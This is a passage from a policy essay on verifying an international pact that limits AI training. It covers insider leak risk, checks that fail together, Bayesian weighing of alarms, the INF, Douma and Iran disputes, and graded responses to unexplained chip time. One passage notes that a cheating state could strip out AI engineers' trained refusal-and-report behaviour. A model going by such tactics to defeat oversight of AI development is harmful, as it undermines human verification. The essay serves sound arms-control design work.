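Replacing researchers with AI lowers the chance of a leak less than it first appears to. Suppose B's 300 insiders are 150 researchers and engineers, 100 people who build and maintain the site, and 50 officials and guards. If AI does nine-tenths of the research, 15 researchers remain and n falls to 165. If each insider has a 0.2 per cent chance of leaking in a year, the yearly chance of a leak drops from 45 to 28 per cent. To get down to 30 insiders, B would also have to do without most of the people who build and maintain the site.

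Technicians are hard to replace. Teague and colleagues cite Meta's account of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 30,000 chips would have about 14 interruptions a day, some of which need a person to reseat a cable or clean a connector. But B could tell the technicians that they were working in a bank's data centre. If all 100 builders and maintenance staff believed this, n would fall to 65 and the chance of a leak to 12 per cent.

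A smaller group would probably also have a lower p, because B could pick only its most trusted people and watch them more closely. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI engineers to refuse forbidden work and report it. B could remove that training, but the people it needed to do so would then know about the violation.

Whistleblower schemes and interviews are most useful in a pact's early years, before AI has replaced many of the insiders and while the monitoring hardware is still unfinished.

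### Checks that fail together

Suppose A relies on custody records, satellite pictures and insiders, and each has a 50 per cent chance of exposing B's project. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so A has an 87.5 per cent chance of finding it. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a single cause disables all three, and they otherwise fail independently, A's chance falls to 0.7 × 87.5, or about 61 per cent.

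More checks of the same kind wouldn't help much. A fourth would raise the chance of detection to about 66 per cent, and even a hundred couldn't raise it above 70, because the common cause would disable them all. Putting one of the original three beyond B's reach would raise the chance to 76 per cent.

Several causes could disable more than one check.

| What B's government does | Evidence it weakens together | Evidence that remains |
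|---|---|---|
| Makes its own AI chips | Foreign sales records, customs data, chip custody | Power and cooling, insiders, foreign suppliers of chipmaking machines |
| Puts the project on a secret military site | Utility records, building permits, inspections, interviews | Satellite pictures, custody of imported chips, foreign intelligence |
| Buries the site and generates its own power | Satellite pictures, grid records | Chip custody, equipment suppliers, a larger construction crew |
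| Forbids staff to travel or meet foreigners | Interviews, whistleblowers, foreign recruitment of sources | Chips, power, and the ban itself |

A secret military site is the most worrying of these, because B can defend it as ordinary military secrecy and A loses most of the evidence that depends on B's cooperation. If B also made its own chips, A would have little to rely on besides satellites and spies.

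If one intelligence agency supplies the satellite pictures, the intercepted messages and the defector's story, analysts may misread all three because of the same mistaken belief. Pictures from a second country's satellites, examined by people who haven't heard the defector's story, would be a more independent check, even if the pictures were less sharp.

Of all the evidence, B probably has the least influence over the production records of TSMC and the three memory makers, as long as it still depends on them. If B is China, it controls none of those companies. China would be in a worse position if it were looking for a hidden American project, because Nvidia and Micron are American and the US government has a great deal of influence over Taiwan and South Korea. China could reasonably ask to put its own inspectors in the chip and memory factories before agreeing to have its chips counted.

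## From findings to a verdict

If A finds a hidden building in B, or an inspector finds chip time that B can't explain, someone has to decide whether B has broken the pact. The evidence will rarely be conclusive, and the people who judge it will have their own interests.

### Who makes the accusation

| | INF treaty | OPCW in Syria, since 2018 | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathers evidence | Each side's intelligence agencies, after inspections ended in 2001 | A fact-finding mission | Inspectors and analysts |
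| Who declares a violation | The rival government | A separate team that can name the culprit | A board of 35 states, by vote |
| Who decides what follows | The rival government | Member states and the UN Security Council | The board and the Security Council |

Pressure can affect each stage. Inspectors may soften a finding to keep their access. The head of the agency, who signs the report, depends on governments for the budget and perhaps for a next job. In late 2025, Argentina nominated Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, for UN Secretary-General, and any permanent member of the Security Council can block his appointment. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though no public evidence suggests that it has affected his reports on Iran. Member states tend to vote with their allies. A rival government may make accusations too readily because it wants to leave the treaty, or stay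 silent because it wants a trade deal.

An AI pact could reduce some of this pressure by giving the inspectorate's head a single term and no power to edit technical findings. The inspectors would report their measurements and how well each explanation fits them, and the parties would decide whether the findings amount to a breach.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that B is violating the pact. A check raises an alarm in 80 per cent of cases with a violation and in 5 per cent of cases without one.

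In 1,000 such cases, 50 would be violations, and the check would catch 40 of them. It would also raise about 47 false alarms among the 950 innocent cases. Only 40 of roughly 87 alarms would be real, so an alarm raises the chance of a violation to about 46 per cent. Without an alarm, the chance falls to about 1 per cent, because only 10 of the remaining 912 or so cases would be violations.

A second, independent check with the same error rates helps a great deal:

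| Result | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 46% |
| Two alarms | 93% |
| One alarm, one silence | 15% |
| Two silences | 0.2% |

This works only if the checks are independent. If half of the first check's false alarms came from a fault that also set off the second check, two alarms would mean only a 56 per cent chance of a violation.

The answer also depends on what people believed beforehand. This alarm is 16 times as likely if there is a violation as if there isn't, so a government that had put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent should raise it to 14 per cent after one alarm, while a government that started at 20 per cent should raise it to 80. They could agree about every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts. Inspectors can't settle that disagreement, but they can publish the ratio of 16, which doesn't depend on anyone's suspicions.

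How sure A needs to be depends on what it plans to do. If a false accusation would do nine times as much harm as failing to act on a real violation, A should accuse B only when the chance of a violation is above 90 per cent. Asking B for an explanation does much less harm if B is innocent. If it does a twentieth as much harm as failing to act on a real violation, it is worth doing once that chance is above about 5 per cent.

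No instrument can determine these ratios. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a full nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not findings from seismology.

### The INF missile dispute

The INF treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. The department withheld the missile's name and the evidence because either might have shown Russia how American intelligence followed the tests. Russia denied the charge and asked for details. American officials did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017.

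In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had flown the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then flown the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. The treaty let Russia test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. Each flight could look lawful by itself. The US case against Russia depended on both flights using the same missile, which outsiders couldn't check.

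The United States shared more of its intelligence with its NATO allies, and the Dutch government told its parliament that its own sources confirmed the missile's existence. In December 2018 NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation. A month later Russia showed foreign military attachés a launcher and a missile canister, and said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. Most NATO members did not attend, because looking at a canister does not reveal the missile's range.

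Russia complained in turn that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which the United States denied. In August 2019, sixteen days after leaving the treaty, the United States fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from a similar launcher on land. American officials said the launchers in Romania lacked the necessary equipment, but Russia had no right to inspect them.

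The American charge was probably correct. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, and a Ukrainian source told journalists that one had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. But this evidence came eleven years after the accusation, and for most of that time governments without their own intelligence on the missile had to decide which side to believe.

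An AI pact would face the same difficulty if A learned of a forbidden run from a spy in B's ministry. Daley suggests that a jointly trusted panel could test monitoring methods in private and publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are. The panel could also examine secret evidence of a violation, though A would probably show it only evidence whose source it was willing to lose. If the spy's tip leads to an inspection, A can base its accusation on what the inspectors find.

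### Douma

On 7 April 2018, dozens of people died in an apartment building in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus that Syrian government forces were besieging. Rescue workers blamed chlorine dropped from a helicopter. A week later the United States, Britain and France, three of the OPCW's most powerful members, bombed Syrian government sites. They had committed themselves to an answer before the OPCW's inspectors reached the building.

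The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported in March 2019 that it had reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. The case centered on two gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace above the dead and the other on a bed in a second building. The mission had no authority to say who was responsible.

Two months later an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer, leaked online. He judged from the damage that someone had more likely placed the cylinders by hand than dropped them from an aircraft, which would suggest that the rebels had staged the scene. That November WikiLeaks published an email from another inspector, Brendan Whelan, who had complained in June 2018 that a rewritten draft of the interim report misrepresented the evidence. The dissenters argued that the traces of chlorinated chemicals were very small and could have come from innocent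 sources. They also pointed out that toxicologists the team consulted had doubted that chlorine would make victims collapse and foam at the mouth so quickly.

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, replied in February 2020 after an inquiry into the leaks. He said Henderson was not a member of the mission and had worked without authorisation and with incomplete information. Whelan had left the organisation in August 2018, before the mission did most of its analysis. Three outside experts had also studied the cylinders for the mission, and their results supported its report. Arias thought the two men could not accept that the evidence didn't support their opinions.

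In January 2023 a separate OPCW team, which did have authority to name culprits, concluded that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders, killing 43 people whom the team had identified. The team had considered and rejected the possibility that the attack was staged. Syria had refused to admit the team, and Russia rejected its report. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medical staff who had treated the victims told journalists that officials had pressured them to deny the attack to investigators.

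The later evidence strongly supports the OPCW's conclusion. The dissenters' complaint about how managers handled the drafts is a separate matter, and the OPCW could have dealt with it much better. If the March 2019 report had included Henderson's calculations next to the outside experts', readers could have compared them. Because they first saw his work in a leak, Russia could present it as the truth that the OPCW had tried to bury.

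### Iran since June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had been removing experienced inspectors for years, and the IAEA had spent six years asking about uranium traces at undeclared places. On 9 June Grossi accused Iran of secretly obtaining and analysing confidential agency documents, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). Three days later the board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, AFP reported in *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

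The same day, Iranian media published documents that they said came from Israel and proved that Grossi worked with it. Israel Hayom found no concrete evidence in them (*Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, 2025), but it is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral. Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

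The IAEA board's finding against Iran was mostly about old events. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025) lists three places where Iran had not declared nuclear material or activities, all part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. The breach was Iran's failure to cooperate, since it had cleaned up locations and given explanations that the agency did not find credible. The board also found that the agency couldn't verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material, which is easy to misread as evidence that it had.

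In late June Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's reasons were safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks. Inspectors were back at many undamaged sites by November 2025. But when the agency's board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium that month, Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming inspections at the bombed sites (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025).

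Another war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending it, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran still did not let inspectors into the bombed sites. That month it also threatened legal action over the leak of a confidential IAEA report, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*.

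The IAEA's statute obliges its board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four Western sponsors of the eventual referral list five board meetings, from June 2025 to June 2026, at which members put off reporting Iran. The board reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association, in *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), expects no action from the Council because either country can veto it.

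Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That can't be true of the original finding, which the board made the day before the bombing began. The argument is stronger for the later refusals, since Iran has some reason to worry about letting people into sites that its enemies have bombed and might bomb again.

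The dispute remains unresolved. Before the 2025 strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, and nobody outside Iran has verified it since. The agency believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In November the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" towards the inspectors' return, Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported. In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, repeated that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's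 *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

### Rules to settle before the first dispute

The inspectorate should publish its methods and error rates before it suspects anyone, so that neither side can choose the standard of proof after seeing the result. It may have to keep some details from the public because they would help someone cheat, but both parties should see them.

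Any inspector who worked on a finding should be able to attach a short signed dissent, and the inspectorate should answer it in the same document. Inspectors who leave before the report is finished, as Whelan did, should have the same right. A dissent shouldn't block the report, because B might then be able to stop it by recruiting just one inspector.

B should also have a chance to explain before anyone accuses it publicly. Baker and colleagues note that studies of arms control recommend a standing commission of experts for this purpose. The INF treaty had one, but it met only twice during the missile dispute, so a right to consult isn't enough without a deadline. Ten days might be reasonable if B has already sent the inspectors fingerprints of the relevant records and can't rewrite them in the meantime.

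Refused access needs its own rule because it is often weak evidence. Suppose a guilty host would refuse a visit 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent host with military secrets would refuse 20 per cent of the time. A refusal then raises the probability of guilt from 5 per cent to only 14 per cent. If the site has just been bombed, and half of innocent hosts would refuse while the guilty rate stays the same, the probability rises to only about 6 per cent. If inspectors had to prove a hidden violation before anyone could act, B could refuse every visit with little consequence.

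Baker and colleagues suggest defining a refusal as a procedural violation in itself, and also mention presuming that a host who refuses is hiding something. The procedural rule suits the testing pact better, because B would face a known penalty for refusing and the parties wouldn't have to pretend to know what was in the building. The only exception should be physical danger confirmed by someone other than B, and even then B would have to hand over records and allow remote cameras where possible.

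The pact should also forbid attacks on any site it covers. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of those sites every January. A similar promise between A and B wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but it would oblige the inspectorate to report an attack as a breach, which would greatly weaken Eslami's objection.

### An ambiguous reading in B's data centre

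Suppose that over a hundred days inspectors can't account for 0.9 million of B's 5 million declared chip-days. Measurement error might explain 0.5 million of that. A forbidden run needs 2.9 million, so B can't have completed one in this period, but it may be spreading one over four such periods. If this reading has the same error rates as the alarm described earlier, there is a 46 per cent chance of a violation. Baker and colleagues describe five responses to ambiguous findings, each more severe than the last.

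**Clarification** comes first. B might reply that a cooling fault had halved the speed of 18,000 chips throughout the period, which would account for exactly 0.9 million chip-days. The inspectors can test this. If it is true, the chips should have run hot and drawn less power, and the repair orders should match fingerprints that B sent weeks earlier.

If doubts remain, the inspectors can begin a **focused investigation**, with more interviews and frequent sampling at the suspect site. If B has hidden the 0.9 million chip-days behind false records, those records cover 18 per cent of its chip time. Even if a rerun exposes a false record only half the time, 25 random checks have a 91 per cent chance of finding at least one. If all 25 find no false record, the chance of a violation falls from 46 to about 7 per cent, unless B has a way to fool every rerun. Baker and colleagues add that the burden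 of these investigations would give B a reason to keep its records in order.

**More intrusive checks** would reveal some of B's secrets. The sealed room could output more than a pass or fail, although Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes might reveal an algorithm. People could also read the declared records and code directly. Baker and colleagues would start with B's employees who know the work and let inspectors see the code only as a last resort. It would be sensible to try neutral specialists in between, because B has less to fear from them than from A's engineers.

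A **precautionary pause** would switch off some or all of B's declared chips during the investigation. At 2 dollars per chip-hour, idling all 50,000 would cost 2.4 million dollars a day, so A might demand a pause just to slow B down. The pact could discourage this by making A idle the same number of its own chips, and by compensating B from a common fund if the inspectors clear B. Pausing the declared chips would not stop any chips running at a hidden site.

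Finally, Baker and colleagues suggest **partial penalties** to stop a state from assembling a large violation out of many small ambiguous ones. The pact could base the penalties on the number of unexplained alarms. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, 120 inspections a year would produce about six alarms in a compliant state. If the false alarms were independent, such a state would have fifteen or more in only about one year in a thousand. Before applying a penalty, inspectors would need to check that the alarms didn't all come from one faulty sensor. The penalty should also be easy to reverse. For example, the pact could halve the size of B's permitted training runs for three months.
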